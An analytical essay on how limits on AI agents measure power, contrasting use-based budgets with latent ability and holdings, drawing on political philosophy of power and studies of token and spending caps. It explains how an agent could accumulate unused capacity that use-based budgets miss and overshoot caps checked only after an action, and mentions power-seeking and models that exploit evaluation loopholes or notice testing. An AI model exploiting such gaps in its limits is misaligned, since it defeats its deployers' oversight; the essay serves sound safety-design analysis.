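# Latent and exercised power in limits on AI agents

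## What a limit on an AI agent's power can measure

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, for instance by sending messages, running programs, changing files or buying things. People who deploy agents usually limit them, such as by capping their spending or the number of steps in a task. A limit can measure what an agent does, what it could do, or what it has at its disposal. These measures can differ because power is an ability to bring about outcomes, and an agent can have an ability without using it. For example, an agent with the password to a company's bank account has the power to empty the account even on days when its withdrawal count is zero.

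### What makes a system an agent

The broadest definition of an agent in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) paraphrases it as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. For current systems, people mostly want a narrower definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI systems that adapt to complex tasks, use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight. The field has no agreed definition, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 deployed agents without proposing one. To be included, a system needed some autonomy, the ability to break a high-level objective into steps, direct interaction with an environment, and enough generality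 to handle vague instructions. In practice, a system met the interaction criterion if it had write access to a computer and could choose which tools to use.

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text. In the usual arrangement, described by Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries the plan out and revises it as results come back. What the system can do depends on the tools attached to it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, treats them as defining the agent's action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. For example, a model that can only describe an investment strategy can place the trades once it has a trading tool. Because agents can act through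 tools, they raise a safety problem that chatbots mostly do not. A chatbot's harmful output often needs a person to act on it, as Staufer and colleagues observe, whereas an agent can break into a website by itself.

### Limits that do not depend on the goal

A developer who knew exactly what goals an agent had, and approved of them, would have less need to limit the agent. Two kinds of failure make an agent's goals hard to know. In goal misspecification, the objective the developer writes down does not fully capture what the developer intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new situations. Testing catches some of these failures, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

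A limit on power can cap some of the harm an agent does, even if nobody knows whether the agent has a bad goal or a good goal and poor judgement. In either case, an agent that can spend at most $100 cannot lose its owner more than $100 through purchases.

A more ambitious argument for limiting power is that agents will tend to seek it. It claims that power is a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning that it is useful for a very wide range of final goals, so agents with quite different aims would all have reason to acquire it. Standard examples of such goals are money, information and staying in operation. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent in this sense but doubts that power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical proofs do not prove what they are supposed to. Tarsney, who discusses both, finds at least some truth in the claim but thinks it may predict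 rather little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. He expects it to predict more where an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

The $100 ceiling does not depend on any of this, because it bounds the loss under every goal, including goals for which extra power is useless. The convergence claim does give a reason to expect pressure on the limit, since if it is even partly right, agents will tend to gather whatever power the limit still allows. Tarsney's doubt about ranking makes measurement harder, though. Without some idea of what either agent is for, there may be no answer to whether an agent with four accounts at florists has more power than one with three accounts at steelworks.

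### Use, ability and resources

Accountants have words for part of the distinction. A *stock* is a level at a point in time and a *flow* is a change over a period, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter for the 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts. Stocks build up from earlier flows. The water in a bath is a stock, and the water the tap adds each minute is a flow.

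An agent's use of its power is a flow: so many orders this week, so many files changed. Its resources, such as money, computing power and access to accounts, are a stock. Ability fits less neatly. It is a standing condition, true of the agent at a given moment in the way that a stock is, but it consists in what the agent could bring about from there, and nobody can count that by taking an inventory. (The political theorist Peter Morriss separated power from both its use and its sources on much these lines.)

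Many of the budgets that people write for agents count use. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give a formal version. Each kind of consumption $i$ has a fixed allowance $b_i$, a monitor adds up the amount consumed so far, $c_i(t)$, and the agent must keep

$$c_i(t) \le b_i .$$

Ye and Tan's sample figures include 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services and five dollars of external cost. The contract ends when any one allowance runs out. They call these limits resource constraints, which is a little confusing here because they compare each allowance with consumption, a flow added up over time. The unspent part of an allowance is also a stock, but it changes only through use.

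Ye and Tan describe an incident from late 2025 in which two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and it cost $47,000. A cap on consumption handles that case very well. Simple caps of this kind are also standard, and all eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared can limit the number of iterations and the running time.

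A budget can also charge for effects on the outside world. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) defines the charge on an effect as the loss that would remain, over a chosen horizon, after all available compensation, recovery and revocation. In its running example, fifty agents share a ceiling of $250,000, and the system blocks any effect whose charge would push an account over its budget. Such a charge is closer to what matters for safety than a count of tokens. But opening an account with a supplier would incur little or no charge if somebody can close the account again, because revocation undoes the effect. The charges would arise when the agent makes purchases through the account.

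Gaps like this matter more for an agent that plans than for an ordinary program. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets as part of what an agent has to reason about, because the agent generates and revises courses of action under constraints of information, resources, authority and time. If no budget counts a step, the budgets give such an agent no reason to avoid it.

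One alternative is a *holding limit*, which caps what the agent has at its disposal at a given time, whether or not the agent uses it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability, offers a strong case for watching resources. It argues that any agent with goals needs resources, so whoever controls them has leverage over what the agent chooses to do. Computing power is the clearest example. More of it lets an agent run larger swarms, with more memory and more steps of reasoning, whereas more food does not let a person think much more.

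A tally of resources can still mislead about ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that additional resources may be irrelevant to the task, unreliable or effectively restricted, and that some improve monitoring and recovery. Access also changes during a deployment, for example when operators widen a system's role. An agent with nine keys to an empty warehouse has very little power, but it would have much more if someone filled the warehouse, even though it would still have nine keys.

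Ye and Tan's contracts limit ability crudely, through a list of permitted skills, so that an agent engaged for data analysis may not call payment services even where it technically could. The list only permits or excludes each skill, and doesn't measure how much an agent could do with the skills it has. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a graded limit, a legal ceiling on a system's "agency level", by analogy with emission standards and nuclear material thresholds. These two differ in kind, because an emission standard ordinarily caps a flow and a nuclear material threshold caps a holding. An agency level would be a standing property of the system as built, which makes it the right sort of quantity for a limit on latent power, but it is not itself power, because even a highly agentic system cannot buy anything without an account to act through.

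### The purchasing agent

A small example distinguishes the three counts. An agent works for ten days and starts with no purchasing accounts. On each of the first nine days, it may open one account or do nothing. On day ten, it may place one round of orders through any subset of its accounts, and each account it uses changes the world by one unit. Its budget allows three units of change, and opening an account uses none of it.

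The accounts are interchangeable and do not lapse, so an agent with more accounts can leave the extra ones idle and do anything that an agent with fewer could do. The florists-and-steelworks problem therefore does not arise. For any goal that concerns what gets ordered, more accounts mean at least as much power.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn to act from rewards, has standard terms for problems of this kind, and formal definitions of power build on them.

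The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the example, the state is $s_t = (t, n_t, c_t)$, where $t$ is the day, $n_t$ is the number of open accounts and $c_t$ is the number of units charged so far. The agent starts in state $(1, 0, 0)$.

An *action*, $a_t$, is one of the choices available in a state. On days one to nine, the agent can either open an account or do nothing. On day ten, an action is a subset of the accounts, so an agent with nine accounts has $2^9 = 512$ possible actions before the budget is applied, including ordering nothing.

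A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. "Open an account every day, then order through two of them" is a policy, and so is "always do nothing".

A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, and so represents the agent's goal. One reward function might give a point for every unit of change on day ten, while another might give a single point for ordering nothing that day. Not knowing the agent's goal then means not knowing $R$.

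The *discount rate*, $\gamma$, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward $k$ days away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, a point on day ten is worth about 0.39 of a point on day one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which calls this number the discount factor, notes that $\gamma$ can be 1 when a problem's length is fixed and known, as it is in the ten-day example, which uses $\gamma = 1$.

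*Optimal value* is the most reward, summed over time and discounted, that an agent could expect to collect from a given state under the best policy available to it:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \mid s_t = s, \pi \,\right].$$

Suppose the reward is one point per unit of change, and the agent reaches the morning of day eight with no accounts. It can still open one account on day eight and another on day nine, then order through both on day ten, so the optimal value of that state is 2. (At $\gamma = 0.9$ it would be 1.62, because the points arrive two days later.) Optimal value depends on the state and the goal, not on what the agent goes on to do, so it is 2 even if the agent sits idle until the end. For this reason, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, interpret optimal value as the agent's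 ability to achieve the goal $R$. It depends heavily on that goal; if the only reward is a point for ordering nothing, the optimal value is 1 in every state, with or without accounts.

Suppose the agent opens an account on each of the first nine days. On the morning of day ten it is in state $(10, 9, 0)$. If it had idled for those nine days, it would be in $(10, 0, 0)$, unable to order anything from anyone. In both cases the budget shows no units charged and three remaining. The agent has not placed any orders yet, and whether the cap of three would hold once it does depends on who or what enforces it. So far, the budget has not limited the agent's growing ability to place orders, because opening accounts uses no units.

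## Morriss on power as an ability, its use and its sources

Morriss distinguished power from its use and its sources in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, published in 1987 and reissued in 2002 with a long new introduction. By 1987, political scientists had spent about thirty years arguing over who held power in American cities, and much of the argument was about what they meant by the word. Morriss asked the more basic question of what anyone needs a concept of power for. In *Power*, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005) reports that he could find no other author who had addressed that question.

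### What a concept of power is for

Morriss distinguishes practical, moral and evaluative contexts. In practical contexts, people need to know what others could do for them or to them. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who says that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. The CIA wants to know what an official could do in return for the money, which may be something he has never done before, so a record of his past actions is of limited use.

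Moral contexts are about responsibility. People earn praise and blame for what they do or fail to do, not for the powers they have, so Morriss thinks power matters here mostly because people can escape blame by showing that they lacked it. An alibi works because someone who was in another town could not have committed the crime, and a bystander who cannot swim has an excuse for not rescuing a drowning man. If power were the same thing as its use, every bystander who stayed on the bank, including those who could swim, would have lacked the power to help and so would have an excuse.

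In evaluative contexts, people judge whole societies by whether citizens have the power to meet their own needs and by how far they are free from the power of others. A country where anyone can see a doctor does better on the first measure than one where only the rich can, even in a month when nobody is ill. Morriss adds that a society can deserve criticism for leaving people powerless even if nobody in particular keeps them that way.

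Lukes thinks that this separates power from responsibility too sharply. For him, the powerful are those we can hold responsible for significant outcomes, including officials who could ease a housing shortage and don't. Clarissa Hayward and Lukes debate the point in *Nobody to Shoot?*. Hayward objects that looking for responsible agents misses constraints that many people's uncoordinated actions produce, and that a society could still remedy. But Lukes's amendment also depends on a concept of ability, because an official can hardly be responsible for failing to help unless she could have helped.

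Someone who sets limits on an AI agent is mostly in the CIA's position. A log of the agent's past actions is useful, but they also need to know what the agent could do next.

### Whisky, alcohol and drunkenness

Morriss takes his main distinction from the philosopher Anthony Kenny and illustrates it with whisky. Whisky has the power to make people drunk, even in a sealed bottle. It exercises this power when somebody drinks it and gets drunk. The alcohol is the *vehicle* of the power, the ingredient that gives whisky its effect.

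Kenny complained that philosophers kept trying to reduce powers to their exercise or their vehicles. He accused Hume of the first mistake, which Morriss calls the *exercise fallacy*. He accused Descartes of the second, the *vehicle fallacy*, for reducing the powers of bodies to their geometrical properties. The exercise fallacy implies that an unopened bottle of alcohol cannot make anybody drunk.

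Whisky is a less striking example of the vehicle fallacy, since whisky that contains alcohol almost always has the power to intoxicate. In politics, people often have the resources associated with power without having the power itself. Lukes's examples are sociologists who equate power with wealth and status, and military analysts who equate it with weapons. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam but did not get its way there.

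In the purchasing example, the accounts are the vehicle, placing orders on day ten is the exercise, and the power is what the agent could order.

Kenny also observed, following Aristotle, that many human powers are "two-way", meaning that a person may choose not to use them even when every external condition for using them is in place. Fire, by contrast, burns dry wood whenever the two meet under the right conditions. If a match repeatedly touches dry paper and nothing happens, we can reasonably conclude that it cannot light the paper, but if an official with a pen and a stack of pardons signs none of them, we learn very little about whether he can. An AI agent that chooses among actions is more like the official than the match, so the fact that it has not used a power is weak evidence that it lacks that power.

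*On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) argues that most definitions of power are circular, including those that call it a capacity or an ability, because saying that an agent can do something already means that it has the power to do it. Parietti proposes understanding power through the category of possibility, as opposed to necessity. The circularity objection seems right as a point about definitions, but it poses little problem for measuring power, provided that one can list an agent's possible actions and work out their results without using the word "power".

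A related worry is that abilities make poor explanations. Lukes recalls Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. The joke is a fair criticism of using an ability to explain what happened, but a nurse locking up the opium only needs to know what it would do.

### The case for looking only at use

The political scientists who measured power by its use had a good reason. In the 1950s, C. Wright Mills argued that a small elite held the commanding positions in American society, and that holding those positions mattered more than whether the elite made any particular decision. Floyd Hunter made similar claims about a city of half a million people. Robert Dahl of Yale replied in 1958 that neither had seriously tried to examine a range of specific cases. He proposed defining the supposed ruling elite clearly, collecting a fair sample of key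 decisions on which its preferences ran against those of any other likely group, and checking whether it regularly won.

Dahl then studied New Haven, concentrating on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had started proposals that the city adopted, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and whose proposals had failed. He tabulated these as individual successes and defeats, and treated the people with the highest proportion of successes as the most influential. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

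Nelson Polsby, who defended this approach, worried about claims that nobody could refute. If a theorist may disregard any behavior that conflicts with the theory, no observation can count against it. The same worry applies to AI, because anyone can assert that an agent has enormous hidden powers, and such an assertion shouldn't settle anything by itself.

It is a strong argument for demanding evidence, but it does not show that power is the same as its use. Polsby himself defined power as a capacity. He favoured studying open conflict because it came closest to an experimental test of people's capacities, but a capacity is distinct from the test of it. Dahl's wording shifts in a similar way. In 1957 he first wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A *can* get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Two pages later he described a successful attempt to do it.

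Lukes replies that seeing someone exercise power can be evidence that they have it, and counting their resources can be a clue to how much they have, but neither the exercise nor the resources are the power itself. Similarly, engineers learn what load a rope can bear by breaking a few ropes from the same batch, and the unbroken ropes have strength even though no one has tested them.

Dahl's critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had a different complaint. They argued that people also exercise power by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, so that no recorded decision takes place. This is an important gap in Dahl's method, but the power they describe is still in use, though hidden, and a better observer might find it.

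Lukes had joined this dispute in 1974, in the first edition of his book. He argued there that power can also shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance. He attacked Dahl's school for seeing too little power, yet like them he confined himself to its exercise, saying that A *exercises* power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. In the second edition, he concedes that it was a mistake to define power in this way. Power, he writes, is a capacity that "may never be, and never need to be, exercised".

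### Ability and ableness

Every ability depends on conditions, so Morriss distinguishes *ability*, what an agent could do given suitable conditions, from *ableness*, what it can do in its actual circumstances. A pianist in an airport with no piano has the ability to play a sonata but not the ableness.

*Power to and power over* (2012) explains that Morriss's terms "ability" and "ableness" both refer to potential power, so the distinction between them is not the one between unused and used power. Ability covers all the outcomes an agent could bring about if certain conditions held, and ableness covers the narrower set it can bring about as things stand. The paper then proposes to drop the word "ableness" because it coincides with the paper's own definition of power. Lukes finds the terms artificial and speaks instead of context-transcending and context-bound ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia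 of Philosophy describes a distinction between general and specific abilities that looks closely related.

Removing the obstacles in an agent's way increases its ableness. Lukes points out that an agent's ability, by contrast, is greater the more obstacles it could overcome.

On the morning of day ten, the purchasing agent with nine accounts and three units of budget is able to make three units of change, assuming the budget is enforced. It has the ability to make nine, because it could do so if an operator raised the budget or enforcement failed. An evaluation limited to present conditions would find only the three.

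A deployer needs to know about both. Lukes says much the same about dealing with officials. We want to know their formal powers and what they can do for us or to us as things are, but we may also need to know what they might do in unexpected circumstances or under pressure. How much weight to put on ability depends on how likely the circumstances are to change.

### A vote that nobody has cast

These distinctions are easy to calculate in voting. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each. Ann holds 50, Bob holds 49 and Cleo holds 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. If we measure power by resources, Bob is almost level with Ann and far ahead of Cleo.

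A voter is *decisive* if changing their vote would change the result. For each voter, the other two can vote in four combinations.

| Voter | Votes | Decisive when | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | Bob, Cleo or both vote in favour | 3 of 4 |
| Bob | 49 | Ann votes in favour and Cleo against | 1 of 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | Ann votes in favour and Bob against | 1 of 4 |

Bob, with 49 votes, has no more power than Cleo, with one. Ann needs only one more vote, which either of them can supply. Without Ann, Bob and Cleo together have 50 votes, one fewer than they need.

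This way of counting is known as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, who arrived at it separately. With $n$ voters, if voter $i$ is decisive in $d_i$ of the combinations of the others' votes, the measure is

$$\beta_i = \frac{d_i}{2^{\,n-1}},$$

which gives Ann 3/4, and Bob and Cleo 1/4 each.

These numbers depend only on the shares and the threshold, so they would be the same if the company never held a vote. They also avoid Parietti's circle, because calculating them requires knowing only which combinations of votes produce which results.

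A tally of wins, like the one in Dahl's New Haven study, can give a badly wrong measure of power here. Suppose Ann and Bob vote against the next ten motions, and Cleo votes for all of them. Every motion fails, so the tally shows ten successes for Bob and ten defeats for Cleo. But Bob got what he wanted because Ann happened to want it too. His own vote never mattered, because if he had switched sides on any of the motions, it would have had 50 votes and still failed.

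Ableness depends on how the others will vote. If Ann will vote in favour and Cleo against, Bob is able to settle the matter either way. If Ann changes her mind, he is no longer able to. His ability stays at one combination in four in both cases.

### Measuring resources against other people's

Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, accepts Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness but denies that the vehicle fallacy is always a fallacy. He thinks resources can be a measure of power if they are compared with what others have. His example is money, because the power a sum gives you depends on how money is distributed. A bidder with $1,000 will win most of what she wants at an auction where nobody else has more than $10, but very little where everyone else has $100,000.

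In the company, Bob's 49 votes look impressive in isolation and much less so next to Ann's 50 and Cleo's 1, so Dowding is right that the comparison helps. But relative holdings aren't quite enough to determine power. If the threshold rises from 51 to 52 and the shares stay the same, Ann and Cleo can no longer pass a motion between them. Ann and Bob are then decisive in two combinations each and Cleo in none, so Bob's power has doubled and Cleo has lost hers.

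Dowding can answer this, because he allows in a note that one can identify resources with the rules of the game. If "resources" includes everybody's holdings and the rules for combining them, the resources do determine the Penrose–Banzhaf numbers. But that description of the resources contains everything one needs to work out what each voter could do, and working that out is measuring an ability. Anybody who counts only an agent's own accounts still commits the fallacy.

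Dowding also concludes that strategy belongs in the concept of power itself, which is a more serious challenge to Morriss. With the threshold back at 51, Bob and Cleo can together defeat anything Ann proposes, since she can't reach 51 without one of them. Acting separately, they are much weaker, because if Bob demands a seat on the board in return for his vote, Ann can offer Cleo something smaller for hers. The Penrose–Banzhaf count treats all four combinations alike and leaves out the bargaining that makes some of them more likely than others.

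Groups can also fail to act together even when nobody is playing them off against each other, which is the collective action problem. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out Dowding's argument that some groups fail to secure their interests because they are bad at mobilising, and that it is a mistake to assume somebody must be stopping them. Morriss would agree on this point, since he also denies that someone is always to blame for powerlessness.

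Lukes and Haglund reply that the failure to mobilise is often an effect of power. In the United States, they say, weak laws make it risky for workers to form a union, companies that break those laws face only mild penalties, and a company can usually outlast its workers in a long dispute. Two groups of workers with the same numbers and grievances might then differ in what they can achieve because of what their employers can do.

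Morriss's vocabulary can describe these cases. Bob and Cleo have the ability to block Ann if they coordinate, but they lack the ableness while they can't coordinate. The vocabulary doesn't show how large the gap between ability and ableness is, or what would close it. That requires the strategic analysis Dowding asks for. The same would be true of nine purchasing agents with one account each. Whether they together have as much power as one agent with nine accounts depends on how well they can coordinate, which can't be determined from a list of accounts.

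### Whether power depends on preferences

Bob's ten wins are an example of what Barry called *luck*, the probability of getting what you want without trying. Barry used *decisiveness* for the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose Bob wants a motion to pass, and all four combinations of Ann's and Cleo's votes are equally likely. If he stays at home, it passes only when both of them support it, so his luck is 1/4. If he votes for it, it passes whenever Ann supports it, so the probability rises to 1/2 and his decisiveness is 1/4.

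If Ann and Cleo came to share more of Bob's opinions, his luck would improve. His power would not, on Barry's account, because power depends on how much opposition he could overcome. Dowding earlier defined power on this basis as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, across all the possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. An agent's luck and decisiveness vary with those preferences, but its power does not.

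Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued similarly in a 2005 paper, where they called a preference-based power index impossible. According to Dowding, they locate power in the *game form*, the rules of a game before anyone has assigned preferences to the players, and hold that players exercise their power by playing the game. Dowding's own position in 2008 was slightly different. He held that an agent's power comes partly from the game form and partly from luck, because preferences affect which coalitions are likely to form.

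Suppose that Ann and Bob, in the company example, fall out and always vote against each other from then on. If Ann votes each way equally often, Cleo is decisive half the time instead of a quarter of the time. An index based on preferences would show that Cleo's power has doubled. Braham and Holler's approach implies that her power is the same, because the shares and the rules are the same, and that she only has more occasions to use it.

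Much of this disagreement looks like the difference between ability and ableness. Other people's preferences are part of an agent's circumstances, so they affect what it is able to do now, which is its ableness. But a measure of its ability should average over those preferences or set them aside.

The agent's *own* preferences are a separate issue, and a more important one for limits on AI agents, because deployers often do not know what an agent's goals are. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill still had that power, because not wanting to use it did not change what he could have obtained if he had wanted to. Abizadeh takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what it *might* want. Turner, Smith and colleagues' measure POWER is a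 formal version of this ability view, since it averages over many goals that an agent might have.

Values matter again when one compares the power of different agents. Lukes identifies an easy case, in which one agent can bring about every outcome that another can and more besides. The purchasing agent with nine accounts has more power in this sense than the same agent with two. In harder cases, one has to decide which outcomes matter more. Lukes thinks most people would say a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than a judge who can impose a wider range of lesser sentences, although counting the available sentences would not give that result.

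### Power that works without the holder's intervention

Abizadeh's paper goes on to challenge the idea that power always works through what its holder does. He begins with decisiveness. Three assassins want to push a car over a cliff with their victim inside. None of them can do it alone, any two can, and all three push. Each of them could truthfully say that the victim would have died without his help, so on the usual reading of Dahl's test none of them exercised any power. Abizadeh concludes that something is wrong with the test. He suggests a weaker one, on which an action plays a causal role if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that was sufficient for the outcome. (He adds a condition to exclude potential causes that another cause got in ahead of.)

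The same thing happens at the company when all three shareholders vote in favour. The motion gets 100 votes and would have passed without Bob. Bob's votes still count as a partial cause on Abizadeh's test, because his and Ann's together were enough and Ann's alone were not.

Abizadeh next considers a case without causation. A farmer needs rain today and intends to switch on her rainmaking machine if the sky stays clear. It rains naturally, so she leaves the machine off. Abizadeh holds that she has exercised the power to ensure rain without causing any. This is a very loose use of "exercise", and one may prefer to say that she had a power she did not need to use. Either way, she could guarantee the outcome, and the machine's running hours would not reveal that.

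In Morriss's final example, the powerful person does not act at all. A mafia godfather's men know what he likes, so they kill a police officer who is a threat to him, and they don't tell him that the officer exists. Barry and Dowding would resist calling this power, because they distinguish people who benefit by exercising power from those who benefit passively from what others do. For similar reasons, Dowding describes capitalists as "systematically lucky" when governments protect their interests unprompted, though he allows that they may also be powerful.

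Abizadeh answers by asking what would have happened if the agent had wanted something else. Whatever the godfather wanted, his men would try to bring it about, so the outcome depends on his wishes even though he does nothing. Bob's ten wins do not meet this test, because the motions would have failed even if he had wanted them to pass. The test seems to separate luck from power correctly, without requiring the powerful to act. Abizadeh calls the godfather's kind of power *elicitory*, and reserves the word "exercise" for power that works through intentional action.

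Lukes makes a compatible point about regimes whose journalists censor themselves. A government that gets the newspaper coverage it wants without giving orders has, if anything, more power than one that must keep giving them.

The purchasing agent could also gain elicitory power if its suppliers learned to predict its orders and began shipping goods before it asked for them. The agent would then get what it wanted without placing an order, so a budget that counts its orders would still have three units left.

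## What a budget charged only on use limits and what it leaves open

The purchasing agent has a budget of three units. Whether this limits it to three orders depends on what the budget counts, when each charge occurs, and what happens after the budget runs out.

### How a use-charged budget works

Ye and Tan's contracts can count rounds of work, web searches and computing time, as well as tokens, outside calls and money. Docker's *Budget*, a page of documentation for the company's agent software, lists only dollars, tokens and working time. There is no budget by default, but one sample configuration gives an agent 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. The clock runs only while the agents are working, so a budget can't expire while the user is away.

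*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, which cover an agent's own computation, from external ones, which cover what its actions commit, such as money or stock. In the paper's simulated warehouse, one external budget counts item-weeks of storage, so goods use up the budget even while they sit on a shelf. Most budgets don't count what an agent holds without using.

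The simplest stopping rule appears in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), a paper on choosing which language model should handle each task. The agent may start an action whenever any of the budget $B$ remains, and it finishes that action even if it costs more than what is left. The run stops after the first action that brings the total cost to $B$ or more.

Ye and Tan's monitor works in much this way for tokens because nobody knows how many tokens a call to a language model will use until the call ends, which they describe as a critical limitation. A contract therefore cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the budget, though it can stop later calls. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Docker's software checks between turns, so a run can overshoot by whatever the current turn costs. Its sample error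 message shows a run that used $0.0312 of $0.0300, and Docker advises users in its documentation to leave some headroom.

Ye and Tan's contract ends and counts as violated as soon as consumption reaches the allowance. Their constraint permits the two to be equal, so a contract that spends exactly its budget satisfies the constraint but still counts as violated. Docker's stop is also final, and the user gets a message naming the setting to raise but no offer to continue. Microsoft's cost-control system, TokenOps, tries gentler measures before the cap. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the run to a cheaper model or trims its prompts. At the cap, it refuses every later call until an operator resumes the run.

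All of these rules govern the agent's next action without changing what it already has. If the purchasing agent runs out of units on day ten, its nine accounts stay open.

### An experiment with enforced caps

Ye and Tan report that contracts cut token use by 90% on 70 programming problems. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the contracted agents had a token cap combined with a lower limit on rounds and prompts showing what remained. They averaged 3,461 tokens against a cap of 50,000, so the cap itself probably accounted for little of the reduction.

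Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of capping an agent's budget from the effect of telling the agent about the cap. Their study included 5,835 runs with two openly available models. The agent receives a short Python program with a bug and sends back a corrected version. It learns only how many hidden tests the new version passed, then tries again, for up to ten turns. The main comparison used 136 tasks, with four runs of each task in each of five conditions.

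The researchers first ran other tasks without a cap to estimate how many tokens one attempt uses. They then set three caps, enough for about one, two or four attempts. The main comparison used the middle cap, 1,532 tokens. Before each call, the software added up the tokens already used, the projected length of the next prompt and a reserve of 512 tokens for the answer. If the sum exceeded the cap, the software blocked the call and ended the run.

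| Condition | Runs solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved run | Runs stopped at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 | none |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 | none |
| Cap enforced silently | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 | 253 of 544 |
| Cap enforced, plus an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 | 214 of 544 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 | 229 of 544 |

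Silent enforcement lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens per solved run roughly twelvefold. Much of that reduction came from runs that were making no progress. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and they probably used most of the tokens in that condition.

The cap also stopped runs that would have succeeded. In each capped condition, the number of runs stopped at the cap equals the number that failed, so no capped run failed for any other reason. On a smaller set of 18 tasks, raising the cap from one attempt to two and then four increased the share of runs the agent solved from 63.0% to 70.8% and then 82.4%.

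Telling the agent about the cap didn't help. The announcement gained 4.4 points over saying nothing, but an unrelated sentence of the same length gained 7.2, and the 2.8-point difference is within the noise. A running countdown of the remaining tokens made no difference either. Agents may be bad at using this information. Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments, and in all twenty pairings the models underestimated what they still had to spend more often than they overestimated it. On this evidence, a limit that relies on the agent to pace itself seems unlikely to work well.

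Nabi and colleagues used compressed open models and short repair tasks, and they warn that stronger models or larger software projects could behave differently. A more basic gap, for the question of unused power, is that their agents had nothing to store. Each run began afresh with one broken program, and a proposed fix affected only its test score. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an enforced cap controls token use, but it doesn't test what an agent might do with power it had saved.

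### Day ten, with the check before and after

Suppose that on the morning of day ten the purchasing agent has nine accounts, has been charged no units, and tries to order through all nine.

If the software checks every order beforehand, it allows an order only when $c + 1 \le 3$. Three orders go through and the software blocks the fourth. The agent can choose which three accounts to use, but it can't make a fourth unit of change. The result would be the same with ninety accounts.

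Now suppose the software reads the charge only after the round. The agent has three units left, so it may start the round, and it sends nine orders. The software then reads a charge of nine units and stops the agent, which has already exceeded its budget by six.

With $n$ accounts, the overshoot is $n - 3$ if $n$ is greater than three, and otherwise zero. More generally, the total must be below $B$ before the last action begins, so under an after-the-fact check

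$$\text{final total} < B + m,$$

where $m$ is the largest charge that a single action can incur. For a language model, $m$ is usually modest, because the provider limits the length of each answer. For the purchasing agent, $m$ is the number of accounts. Every account it opens raises $m$ by one, while the allowance stays at three.

Token budgets have a partial remedy, which is to charge for the worst case in advance. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, a study of 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, builds and tests a system of this kind. Before call $i$, the software reserves an amount $r_i$ that should be at least the call's actual cost $c_i$, and it refuses any call whose reservation would not fit. Then

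$$\sum_i c_i \le \sum_i r_i \le B .$$

*MeterRouter* (2026) achieves something similar by converting the remaining money into a hard limit on the length of the next answer.

Khan ran an agent that kept retrying a task under a two-cent spending cap. Five common ways of limiting agents exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, while the system with advance reservations never did. Khan had turned off the models' randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and are much weaker evidence than 30 independent trials. Another 160 runs at varying levels of randomness are better evidence, and none exceeded the cap. Ye and Tan's software did equally well in Khan's tests when it made its check before each call. Their limitation is therefore less absolute than it sounds, as long as someone can put a reliable ceiling on a call's cost.

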